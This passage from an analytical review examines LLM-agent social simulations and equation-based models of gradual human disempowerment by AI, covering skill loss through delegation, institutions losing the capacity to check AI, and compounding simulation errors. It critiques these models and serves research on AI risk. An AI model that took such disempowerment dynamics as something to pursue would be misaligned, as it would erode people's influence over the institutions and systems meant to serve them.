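EconAgent's Phillips curve, the link between high unemployment and slow wage growth, does pass the coin-toss screen. Itkin found that the curve depends on one of the twelve numbers in his fitted formula, the one that describes how much more willing households are to work when prices rise. When goods are short, the simulation's code raises prices and wages together. If households respond by working more, low unemployment coincides with rising wages, producing a Phillips curve. Itkin fitted the formula to invented households that behaved this way and got a correlation of −0.57, close to the published −0.62, without using the correlation in the fitting. When he repeated the procedure with households that lacked this response, he got no Phillips curve.

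Textbooks usually explain the Phillips curve by competition among employers, who have to pay more when few people are unemployed. EconAgent has no employers, so it cannot contain this mechanism. Its own mechanism resembles one that some economists have proposed, in which workers offer more labour when prices rise faster than they expected. But the two explanations lead to different policies. If employers drive the curve, a hiring subsidy might reduce unemployment, but EconAgent cannot simulate one because it has no employers to receive it. A planner could not have learned which explanation was right from EconAgent's match to the curve.

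The strength of the curve also depends on how the question is asked. Itkin asked DeepSeek for household decisions under four conditions, with or without reasoning before the answer, and with the same inflation figure described in plain or stronger words. He then simulated 100 households with the fitted formula.

| | Inflation in plain words | Inflation in stronger words |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before the answer | −0.43 | +0.04 |
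| Reasoning before the answer | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with the reasoning prompt. A researcher could therefore have reported anything from no Phillips curve to one much stronger than the published result. Itkin calls the exact value "a model-and-prompt fingerprint". The Phillips curve in real economies has also shifted from decade to decade, so almost any clearly negative number could have passed as a success.

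The key number has to be near the top of its estimated range to reach the published −0.62. Itkin also rebuilt EconAgent's market and did not use GPT-3.5, so his explanation of the Phillips curve may not describe the original households exactly.

### Problem by problem

The table compares *Urban Dynamics* with existing LLM-agent simulations and gives a verdict on whether the newer simulations repeat, ease or worsen each problem.

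| Problem | *Urban Dynamics* | LLM-agent simulations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of assumptions | Forrester's judgement, drawn as curves | A language model's training text, plus prompts and coded rules | Eased |
| Calibration | None | Modellers often match personas to census data but seldom fit behaviour to people's | Repeated |
| Boundary | No suburbs | No employers in EconAgent, a fixed interest rate in S²-MAS | Repeated |
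| Hidden values | Success counts only inside the city | The modeller's choice of outcomes, plus attitudes that the language model acquired in training | Worsened |
| Many mechanisms fitting one pattern | Many different models would show growth and decline | A Phillips curve without employers | Repeated |
| Inspectability | Anyone can read and change the equations | Anyone with the code can read the prompts, but not the process behind the decisions | Worsened |
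| Surprise offered as proof | Counterintuitive results that a critic can trace to feedback loops | Unexpected group behaviour that may come from the training text or the prompt's layout | Worsened |

Language-model simulations improve on Urban Dynamics because other people can test the model that supplies some of the assumptions. Nobody knew how good Forrester's guesses were, but GPT-4 has been tested, and it predicted the average results of survey experiments at least as well as human forecasters. The improvement is smaller than it looks because the modeller still makes many of the assumptions.

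Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, show this with a thought experiment. They start from the Bass model, a standard equation for how a new product spreads. If F is the share of people who already have the product, the share who adopt it in the next year is

(p + qF) × (1 − F)

where p is the pull of advertising and q the influence of people who have already adopted it. With p at 0.01, q at 0.15 and a fifth of people already owning the product, 3.2% adopt it in the next year. Anyone who disagrees can argue about two numbers.

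Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the Bass model's equation with 100 language-model consumers, such as a technology enthusiast called Novy and a cautious traditionalist called Stony. The modeller has to decide whether one conversation can stand for a year of contact, how many exchanges it may contain, whether to stop the consumers from chatting about the weather, what they remember from last year and how the advertisements are worded. Each of these decisions can affect how fast the product spreads. They describe the result as "staging decisions" instead of modelling them. A critic of the Bass model can examine its parameters, p and q, but a critic of this simulation would have to find the assumptions scattered through prompts and code.

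Calibration has changed less than the use of census data in personas suggests. AgentTorch fitted its simulated New York to recorded infections and unemployment, but in nearly all the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, calibration meant adjusting the prompt, generally to make the agents more believable. Testing on independent data is also harder than it was in 1969, when Forrester could have fitted his model to Boston and tried it on Cleveland. A language model's training text probably covers both cities, so a strict test needs unpublished results or events from after the training ended.

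Boundary errors, where a model leaves out something that matters, are as common as ever and perhaps harder to spot. EconAgent's prompts mention unemployment and the labour market, so a reader could forget that the simulation has no firms. The researchers who simulated the graduation ceremony discovered at the real event that they had left out the families. Researchers can't check a simulation of a new policy this way before the policy exists.

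Hidden values are harder to find in these simulations than in Urban Dynamics. A modeller who counts only deaths, or only the minutes needed to empty a stadium, makes the same kind of choice as Forrester, and a critic can see it from the outcomes reported. But the language model also adds attitudes that no one chose for the simulation, such as the digital twins' greater willingness to pay taxes for healthcare. A critic would not find that bias in the simulation's code.

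Different mechanisms can still fit the same pattern, as Schelling found with his two rules for moving counters, but one extra comparison can sometimes tell them apart. In Itkin's copy of EconAgent, changes in work and changes in spending can both produce a moderate Phillips curve, but they differ in whether households spend a larger or smaller share of their money when unemployment is high. Researchers could check that share very easily, so this problem is easier to reduce than the others.

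A model that only returned what its builder expected would be of little use, but a surprising result needs an explanation. Forrester's claim that cheap housing hurts the poor was startling, but readers could follow it through his equations and dispute any step. When simulated people do something unexpected, the cause is harder to trace. It may be a real social process, a study the language model partly memorized from its training text, or the layout of a persona description, which changed cooperation by 76 percentage points in one test.

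### Finding the assumption responsible

Jaeckel could change one multiplier in Forrester's model and rerun it to see the effect. A critic who thinks Forrester overestimated how many families move for cheap housing can redraw the curve for that effect and see whether Forrester's conclusion still holds. Kaplan and Wein answered their critics in the smallpox dispute in much the same way.

No single weight in a language model, among the billions of numbers set by training, represents the pull of cheap housing. A critic with access to published weights can rerun the simulation exactly, which is useful, but cannot reduce the strength of that assumption by a third. The best available option is to add a sentence telling the personas that they dislike moving, and hope that it changes nothing else. Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, argue that this limitation makes it hard to tell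 whether a simulated pattern reflects a social mechanism or an artefact of the prompt, the training text or the model's architecture.

A model with readable rules can still go unchecked. Larooij and Törnberg note that researchers who tried to replicate older agent models almost never could, and that some published findings turned out to be software bugs. *Urban Dynamics* also went largely untested by its own field, but anyone could test it, and the early critics did.

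Itkin's fitted formulas partly restore this option for critics, but critics have to refit them whenever the language model or the prompt changes.

Tang and Törnberg suggest using the language model earlier. In their framework, it proposes written rules, the researcher accepts or changes them, and the simulation then runs without any language model. As a first test, they gave it a description of Schelling's segregation problem. It proposed that an agent should calculate

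a × (share of neighbours of its own colour) + (1 − a) × (share of neighbouring squares that are empty)

and move if the result is below a threshold. Schelling's counters looked only at the colours of their neighbours. Tang and Törnberg say that the new rule makes an assumption about empty squares explicit without altering the core mechanism. That seems wrong. Suppose a is 0.5, the threshold is 0.4, and an agent has 30% like neighbours and half its neighbouring squares empty. It scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4 and stays. If only colour counted, it would score 0.3 and move. The rule has given agents a taste for empty space that can outweigh their preference about neighbours.

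A reader can find this quickly because the rule fits on one line. If a language model had made every move itself, the same preference could have affected the whole board without anyone noticing. Tang and Törnberg also admit that the language model may have remembered Schelling's paper, so they tried the framework on a less established subject, how people keep quiet when they think their opinion is unpopular. Written rules give up the flexibility that drew modellers to language models.

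## What do aggregate models of human disempowerment by AI show?

The argument for gradual disempowerment starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this need from the deliberate control that voters, strikers and consumers exert. A firm has to pay people because it needs workers, and make things people want because it needs customers. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. A government likewise needs its citizens' taxes and cooperation. Every society so far has depended on its members, so nobody has seen how institutions behave without that need.

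### The argument as loops

Firms that hand work to AI cut their costs, and their competitors have to follow, so a smaller share of income reaches workers. Workers and employers also see less point in training for jobs that AI may soon do, so people's skills fall further behind and more work moves to AI. The expectation alone can stop the training before AI is able to do the job.

None of this has to make people poorer. If a country's output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, total wages stay at 60. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of share relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people struggle to meet basic needs.

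A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Citizens with less education and influence are easier to replace, so the state comes to rely on AI revenue even more. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a state with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live largely on oil. It claims that most of their citizens are in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the government spends part of the oil money on public jobs and subsidies. The comparison works better without that claim, because Saudi citizens live fairly comfortably but have almost no say in who governs them, which is close to relative disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it grew rich on oil and has remained one, so citizens may be able to keep their influence if they secure it first.

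In culture, AI writes more of what people read, selects more of what they see, and takes part in more of the conversations that shape their opinions. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, describes the resulting loss as self-concealing. People notice losing a job, but they judge cultural change by values it may already have altered. In his account, altered values lead to different politics, then to weaker regulation, faster adoption of AI and further changes in values.

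These loops also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and media, which leads to rules that favour more replacement. The economy is thus changing the politics that a society would normally use to correct it.

All these loops are reinforcing, but a system dynamics modeller would next ask how strong they are, because a reinforcing loop has little effect if the balancing loops around it are stronger. Kulveit and colleagues make their case in words, but several groups have since written equations for parts of it. These groups call their models dynamical systems, which in system dynamics terms are feedback models.

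### Skill and delegation in two equations

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, follow two stocks. (This is not the Park who built Smallville.) H is human capability, from 0 for no skill to 1 for full competence. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The AI's own capability, K, is a fixed number on the same scale as H. The rates of change are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

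dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation gives the change in people's skill, H, as learning minus forgetting. People learn at a speed α, but only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn faster if they already have some skill (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people who have lost all their skill start learning again. Forgetting has a speed β and increases with both current skill and the share of tasks delegated, D.

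In the second equation, people hand over work at speed γ when the AI is better than they are, and take it back when they are better. The other term is social pressure of strength δ, which makes people delegate more when others do. D̄ is the average share that others delegate. The factor D(1 − D) makes change slow when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

If everyone is alike, D̄ equals D, and the second equation becomes

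dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD]

D(1 − D) is positive whenever people delegate some tasks and keep others, so delegation grows when the bracket is positive. Dividing the bracket by γ and rearranging gives the condition

H < K + (δ/γ)D

If K is 0.6, δ/γ is 0.5 and D is 0.2, the dividing line is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. People with a skill of 0.65 are better than the AI but still delegate more each year because their colleagues do, while people with a skill of 0.75 take work back.

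The line alone doesn't determine the outcome, because skill changes and the line moves with D. Suppose people start at a skill of 0.65, with γ at 0.5 and Park and colleagues' baseline learning and forgetting speeds of 0.05 and 0.03. In the first time step, learning adds about 0.0092 to their skill and forgetting removes 0.0039, so skill rises even though delegation is growing. After about 17 steps, skill reaches the line at roughly 0.72. People then start taking work back and end with full skill and no delegation.

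If people forget at 0.10 instead of 0.03, forgetting takes away 0.013 in the first step. Skill falls, which makes the AI more attractive, and the extra delegation leaves less practice. People end up with no skill and delegate everything. The AI and the starting point are the same in both cases, so a planner who knew only how good the AI was could not have predicted the outcome.

### The threshold

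Park and colleagues then simulated 100 individuals who follow these equations with some random variation, with the AI failing in 5% of time steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. When they varied one parameter at a time, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92.

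However, Park and colleagues' own analysis shows that the two equations have no threshold at 0.85 when randomness is left out. A fully skilled society that delegates nothing is then stable for every K below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to random variation, which pushes some individuals across the dividing line.

The starting point seems to matter at least as much. The simulated individuals begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, and γ and δ are equal. At a K of 0.85, the line then starts at 0.95, well above their skill. The equations collapse from that start even without randomness, and within about 15 steps skill is falling while delegation accelerates. If people start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2%, the line is at 0.87 and they take work back from the first step. The threshold of 0.85 therefore depends partly on how skilled the simulated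 people were when the AI arrived. The simulations also set the breadth of tasks AI can do to 0.7, a parameter that appears in neither equation.

To estimate the capability of real AI, Park and colleagues divided language models' scores on four tests (general knowledge, coding, medical licensing and the bar exam) by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, so by this measure the world crossed the threshold more than three years ago. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds, since exams can overstate competence at work. The model also can't predict when the collapse would become visible, because a time step is a study session in one of its calibrations, a week in another and a month in two more.

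### What the data support

Each of those four calibrations derives a forgetting rate, β, from one published result. Students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions for four sessions scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who hadn't, which gives −ln(0.83)/4 = 0.047 per session. Experienced doctors found 21% fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after 12 weeks with AI assistance, which gives 0.02 per week. The other two rates come from satellite navigation and from airline pilots. Any single decline produces some value of β, so these results cannot test the model, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The students who used GPT-4 may also have scored lower because they learned less in the first place, rather than because they forgot more.

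The larger test uses PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score in rich countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted the skill equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using internet use as a stand-in for delegation. With three shared parameters, the equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation. Separate curves or straight lines for each country fitted slightly better but needed 16 or 30 parameters, so the model scored better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

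This fit is less impressive than it sounds because most of the variation is the lasting gap between countries such as Finland and Indonesia. In the equation, more internet use lowers skill, yet the countries with the most internet users in 2003 tended to have higher scores. The model almost certainly takes each country's starting score from the data, and the count of three parameters excludes those scores. The trap depends on the delegation equation, but the fit did not use that equation because internet use was supplied as an input. Park and colleagues write that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the thresholds, which they call a hypothesis.

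Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible also needs correcting. They calculate that if AI disappeared when skill was at zero, people would need about 2,000 time steps to get back to 0.5, and they write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. The 2,000 figure assumes that people keep learning at their slow initial rate, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation gives about 92 steps, and their sensitivity analysis, which starts slightly above zero, gives 78. Under full delegation, skill falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in about 70 steps, so losing it takes about as long as regaining it.

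The trap in this model is therefore that people keep delegating while the AI is available. Once their skill is near zero, the AI is better than they are at any non-negligible K, so each of them has a good reason to keep using it.

A policy can make people practise without making them give up AI. At a K of 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided raised average skill in the simulation from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly report that this preserves 92% more capability, but people would still have lost more than two-thirds of full competence. Skill passed 0.5, the level they use as a mark of resilience, only when the requirement reached 40%.

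### Other models of the same kind

Other 2026 models describe similar loops, and some have results that their printed equations don't support.

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models human cognition, the quality of the data on which companies train AI, and AI capability. Wu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people who rely on AI think less, the data get worse, and so does the AI trained on them. They report that beyond a critical level of reliance, the healthy state becomes unstable and the system collapses. But in their equations, human cognition depends only on a fixed level of reliance, not on data quality or AI capability, so the equations do not contain this loop. For any fixed reliance above zero, they have exactly one equilibrium, and it is stable. Cognition declines smoothly as reliance rises, and a society described by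 these equations could always recover by relying on AI less. Wu and colleagues chose their parameters to illustrate three patterns and call the model conceptual.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows AI to either help or harm human abilities. It tracks reasoning in new situations, accumulated knowledge and AI capability. Reasoning and knowledge support each other, and AI can strengthen or weaken each link. When AI strengthened any one of the four coefficients that govern these processes, both human abilities ended higher, and when it weakened one, both ended lower. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge far enough, the healthy state can disappear. The human parameters are illustrative values that reproduce a typical course of ageing between 20 and 60, and the researchers stress that no study has yet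 established a lasting decline caused by AI.

The model closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is in Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026). It tracks institutions' capacity to question and change what AI systems recommend. Each year this capacity shrinks by 8% times the share of decisions delegated to AI, and by another 9% if it goes unused. If institutions delegate half their decisions and don't use this capacity, they lose 13% of it a year and have about 8% left after 18 years. Sahoo reports that they pass a point of no return after about 18 years, or 25 with the usual safeguards.

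Sahoo took the two rates from studies of outsourcing, staff turnover and individual skill loss, some of which measured losses per month. The larger problem is that institutions in the equation can lose capacity slowly or quickly but can never rebuild it, so their eventual collapse is an assumption. He also says that institutions that start strong can hold out, which the equation doesn't allow.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) defines the conditions for a trap more carefully. In its model, people who use AI lose skill, which makes working without it less rewarding and draws in more users. But AI also becomes less attractive as more people use it, which the paper calls crowding. In the basic version, the population can get stuck at either high or low adoption only if skill erosion outweighs crowding. If it does, the outcome depends on the initial levels of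 AI use and skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also has two possible end states, and includes a theorem that delegation can bring gains at first and losses later.

| Model | What it tracks | Loops | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Human skill, delegation | Reinforcing, with two stable end states | Forgetting rates from single results, one fit to school tests, the rest chosen |
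| Wu and colleagues | Human cognition, data quality, AI capability | Described as reinforcing, but only balancing in the printed equations | Chosen |
| Jolakoski and colleagues | Reasoning, knowledge, AI capability | Either direction | Chosen to resemble normal ageing |
| Sahoo, on policy myopia | Institutional capacity, delegation | Reinforcing, with no way to recover | Borrowed from studies of organisations and individuals |

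### People who fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers and contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they leave out how people interpret a new technology and organise against it, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. They also leave out that some people resist because they feel something is limiting their freedom, which psychologists call reactance, and that countries adopt technology under different laws and at different speeds. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world. He expects several branching paths, some with open conflict, and thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could set off the upheaval before the technology arrives.

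The objection applies to Sahoo's equation, in which nothing can restore the capacity that institutions lose. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe forces that have kept institutions in check, such as the eventual collapse of states that fail to meet basic needs, and argue that AI would weaken these forces. Jedlička's historical cases don't settle whether it would. The Luddites lost, and although Hollywood's writers won limits on AI by striking in 2023, the strike worked because studios needed writers.

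A hypothetical backlash term in Park and colleagues' second equation makes the disagreement more precise. If backlash reduces delegation in proportion to how common delegation is, the bracket becomes γ(K − H) + δD − ρD, where ρ is the strength of the backlash. This example keeps K at 0.6, γ at 0.5, δ at 0.25 and the baseline speeds of learning and forgetting, and starts with almost no skill and nearly everything delegated. If ρ is 0.5, twice the social pressure δ, the bracket stays positive and people delegate everything. If ρ is 0.75, delegation settles at 0.3/0.5 = 60%, where the bracket is zero, and people do 40% of the work themselves. That is enough to remove the trap, because at these speeds skill grows back from a low level whenever people do more than 37.5% of the work.

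But people may need skill to resist. If the backlash is ρHD instead, it disappears when skill does, and full delegation stays stable however large ρ is. Jedlička's mobilised citizens fit the first version, and Sahoo's exhausted institutions fit the second. Which version is more accurate depends on whether people who have lost their economic role can still organise effectively, and none of these models provides evidence on this. Jedlička acknowledges that some paths may end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

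### From a possible trap to an actual one

The sounder models show that if skill needs practice, disuse causes forgetting, and people delegate what AI does better, a society can become dependent on AI without anyone choosing it, even when each decision along the way is sensible. People might not correct course if things went badly, contrary to a common objection, because by then taking work back could leave each of them worse off.

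Whether a real society is in this position depends on the strength of the loops, which the equations take as an input. In the example above, people recovered with β at 0.03 but not at 0.10. Averages may also exaggerate the danger. Park and colleagues found that the equations predicted 46% to 152% more loss of skill than the version with individuals, because some individuals keep practising when the average person has stopped.

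Another gap is that the models track skill, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with influence, of which skill is only one source. A radiologist whom a hospital replaces with AI may keep all her skill but lose her bargaining power. A pilot who can no longer land without the autopilot can still vote, own shares and go on strike. To track influence, the state's loop would need a stock for the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and the economy's loop would need one for labour's share of income. Statistical offices already publish figures for both, but none of the models in the table includes either.

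## Could a simulated society reveal a disempowering policy before it is adopted?

The feedback models of disempowerment track people's skills but mostly leave out their influence and resistance. Simulated people might help fill some of that gap, and a council could then test a policy on them before adopting it. But showing that automation grows would not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment, that people lose their influence and that no realistic way to restore it remains. Towns already hand many decisions to contractors and can usually change the contract, so the simulation would have to show whether people could still take a decision back.

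No published LLM-agent simulation seems to directly test whether a simulated society could reveal a disempowering policy before it is adopted. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research agenda, lists delegation to AI and mixed populations of people and AI among its open questions. In a forum post, Jonas, Echo and colleagues propose a sandbox called Explore Policy, in which agents would act out AI's effects on society. In their example, which they note did not come from a real simulation, an equal and an unequal society diverge within a year and can no longer change course by the third year.

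### The nearest simulations

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested how language models share a resource when one agent has more power than the others. In its simulation, SovSim, four agents draw on a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each round, an agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. If every agent takes $15, the pool recovers fully and each agent earns $20 a round, or $240 over the game.

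In one version, all four agents are equal and can each take at most $30. In another, three peasants choose first, and a king then sees what remains and may take all of it. If the peasants take $15 each and the king takes the other $75, he earns $25 and the game is over. A selfish, rational king should therefore wait until the last round to take everything. When GPT-4o played every role, the pool lasted all twelve rounds in every run. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took 96% of the remainder on average and the pool collapsed almost at once. Yet when Borah separately tested whether GPT-4o-mini could work out a sustainable amount, it answered every question correctly.

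Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted fell by 65% on average when one agent, the king, had more power, and by 87% when he could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. Whether the simulation shows that concentrated power is harmful depends on the model. With a king who could take everything but not lie, the pool lasted in every run with GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash, and in none with GPT-5. Borah took the rules from an experiment in which 280 people played a single round in groups of four, so that experiment can't show which model is right about twelve rounds.

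SovSim also doesn't model gradual disempowerment. The king has all his powers from the first round, and the peasants can't talk to one another, punish him or band together, so nobody in the simulation can lose influence or win it back.

A simulation of the market for AI models comes closer to showing how a sensible policy can work against its purpose. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to make monthly decisions for six AI developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder over 40 months, and written rules to represent customers. It examined a policy of keeping the questions and scoring of benchmarks secret. Benchmarks are the standard tests on which developers compete. Developers can't train for a secret test, so its scores should be a better guide to what customers get.

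In all ten language-model runs, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests and widened it on the other three. One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning that mostly measures medical knowledge. If the public test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, a model that scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning gets 0.57. If the secret version weights them equally, the same model gets 0.60, although it is no more useful to a doctor. In the simulation, developers had put more effort into reasoning because other tests rewarded it, so the shift in weights raised their scores.

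This is a real example of a simulation exposing a side effect, but the language models contributed little to it. When Dave and colleagues replaced them with written rules, the change went in the same direction on 12 of the 13 tests. A small comparison about conflicts of interest was more interesting because market concentration moved in opposite directions under language models and under rules. Dave and colleagues call their simulation a hypothesis generator and say the finding still needs a test on real leaderboards.

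### What simulated people could add

Suppose a town replaces its benefits office with an AI system. A feedback model might have one number for how readily people accept the system and another for how strongly they resist it. Simulated residents could do things for which the modeller had no variable. One might ask a neighbour who used to work at the office to check her forms, another might persuade everyone on his street to file the same complaint, and a landlord might have his own AI file 500 objections in a night. The neighbour's help would preserve some skill outside the office, while the landlord's objections might lead officials to stop reading any objections.

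The simulation could help the council even without a reliable forecast, because one plausible path that nobody had considered would be enough to make officials check how they handle mass objections. Jonas and colleagues propose searching for such paths by choosing a bad outcome and steering the runs towards it. Simulated residents might also resist openly, which Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios.

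The agents built so far are less inventive than this case assumes. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in charge of shops, jobs and prices on a map of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents' invitations to talk failed about 97% of the time, mainly because the software capped the number of conversations, yet they kept trying despite thousands of clear error messages. Owners could change their prices but repriced only about 0.3% of the menu items, even when business boomed. Agents that keep using a tool that doesn't work are a poor guide to how people would get round a bad benefits system.

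### What could emerge and what the modeller must write

Regmi and colleagues found that the length of a run changed their conclusions. After two simulated weeks, the correlation between agents' initial and final wealth rankings was 0.96, so the rankings looked almost fixed. After 26 weeks, in a single run, it had fallen to 0.75. Disempowerment would take far longer. At their simulation's rate of text use, simulating 100 agents for 20 years would take about 91 billion tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes), over four times the total for all 91 of their runs. EconAgent covered 20 years with less computation by asking each household for one decision a month, but the modeller then has to specify how a person changes over a month.

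Biases in the agents also matter more over long periods. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), language-model agents discount future rewards more heavily than people do and mind losses less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, €1,000 in twenty years is worth €554 today, and at 10% it is worth €149. An agent with the higher rate has less reason to keep a skill it may need later, and an agent that minds losses less will object less when an office closes. Both biases push a simulated town towards dependence on AI. Researchers also found that digital twins accept hiring by algorithm more readily than people do, which pushes the town the same way. The simulation could therefore raise a false alarm about a policy that real residents would have resisted.

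A language model can still fill in a tax form even if its persona hasn't seen one for ten years. To simulate forgetting, the modeller would have to give each agent a skill score, lower it with a formula and tell the language model that the persona is out of practice. The formula then largely determines the result. In the previous section's example of skill and delegation, people recovered at one forgetting rate and lost all their skill at another.

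A simulation of 1,000 Chinese workers has the same limitation. In *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) set the outcomes in advance: workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI have a 54% chance of leaving or changing occupation, those who stay lose a quarter of their pay, and anyone who acquires AI skills gains 21%. Language models choose whether workers try to learn, so the effort can emerge from the agents, but the reward for learning and the penalty for staying put cannot.

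The case for using language-model agents is strongest when simulating institutions that change their own rules, because laws are text and the agents can propose new ones. *On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents* describes a platform on which agents discuss and vote on policies as a flood approaches a town that needs a dam. A modeller could also let them vote on who may appeal against a decision. Sahoo argues that institutions will come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. Simulated officials might do this unprompted, which would be some evidence for the argument.

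But a program has to enforce any rule the agents adopt, so someone must write each one in code or trust another language model to determine its effects. The regulator in Dave and colleagues' simulation can only choose from a fixed set of escalating interventions.

The agents may also repeat a story from the language model's training data. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents begin in unrestrained conflict and then give up rights to a sovereign in exchange for order, much as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described. His theory is so widely discussed that it was almost certainly in the training data. Recall can't explain a similar drift in a rule-based model. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, written by that model's author, reports that the agents moved towards conformity as conditions grew harsher, although no rule told them to value it.

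No town has relied on AI for thirty years, so the training text contains no history of one. It does contain science fiction about AI, and for recent models it probably contains papers on gradual disempowerment. Simulated residents might therefore behave like people of the early 2020s, or they might act out a scenario from the fiction or the papers.

A modeller can't estimate the behaviour of a half-automated town by averaging a human town and an AI one. In an experiment in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), real people and language-model agents played repeated description games together, and the groups did not change steadily in one direction as the share of agents rose. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that people's habits also change with the tools they use. A persona built from today's surveys therefore describes someone who hasn't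 yet lived with the policy.

### One model in every role

In SovSim, the same language model plays the king and all the peasants. A town simulated this way would have one model playing both the residents and the AI system that handles their claims. The residents would be as capable as the system, so the simulation would lack the gap in ability that leads people to delegate. The two would also tend to make the same mistakes. If the model misreads a housing rule, the system refuses a valid claim and the resident accepts the refusal.

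Using different models for the two sides would reduce shared errors, but the modeller would then set the gap in ability between them by choosing the models. How the prompt describes each side may matter too. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests whether agents favour their own group and how this changes when the prompt presents the others as humans.

Dividing a simulated society into people and AI also misses a likely intermediate stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI agents. A simulated town should therefore include officials and companies that use AI assistants, as well as fully automated services.

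### How errors grow

Suppose a simulation tracks the share of a town's decisions that AI makes. Each month it adds a new error of at most ε, and feedback multiplies the existing error by L. If ε is 0.01 and L is 1.05, the error is at most 0.01 after one month, 0.01 × 1.05 + 0.01 = 0.0205 after two and 0.0315 after three. After T months, the total error e is at most

e = ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

or εT if L is exactly 1. Itkin uses this standard bound for the gap between his average-agent models and the language-model societies they imitate. The same arithmetic applies to the gap between a simulation and a real town.

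| Feedback on errors | After 12 months | After 60 months | After 240 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 (errors shrink) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 (errors persist) | 0.12 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| L = 1.05 (errors grow) | 0.16 | 3.5 | About 24,000 |

A share lies between 0 and 1, so an error bound of 3.5 gives no information. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. If the monthly errors were random and independent, the typical error with L at 1.05 would be about 0.05 after 12 months, but about 0.58 after 60, which is still too large to be useful. A language model's errors are unlikely to be independent, because its biases persist from month to month.

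This is a particular problem for detecting disempowerment, because the feedback loops involved are reinforcing and tend to make L greater than 1. The simulation is most accurate for towns where other forces keep delegation stable, and least accurate where a policy has started a runaway increase in delegation. The errors shrink again near the end of such an increase, because AI's share of decisions can't exceed 100%. The simulation may therefore describe the final state well enough, but it can't reliably predict whether or when a given town will reach it.

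The modeller can estimate the simulated town's L by starting two runs with slightly different shares, such as 0.20 and 0.21. If the gap, averaged over many seeds, grows from 0.010 to 0.018 in 12 months, L is about 1.05. The real town's L may differ.

The simulation can still give some useful answers despite these errors. For example, it might show that a slide starts only if officials no longer handle any cases themselves, which could be true even if the predicted dates are badly wrong. A council could also restart the simulation every year from the town's real figures, which would keep the bound at 0.16. But the early warning would then come after adoption, and would help only while the council could still reverse the policy.

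### Telling a surprise from an artefact

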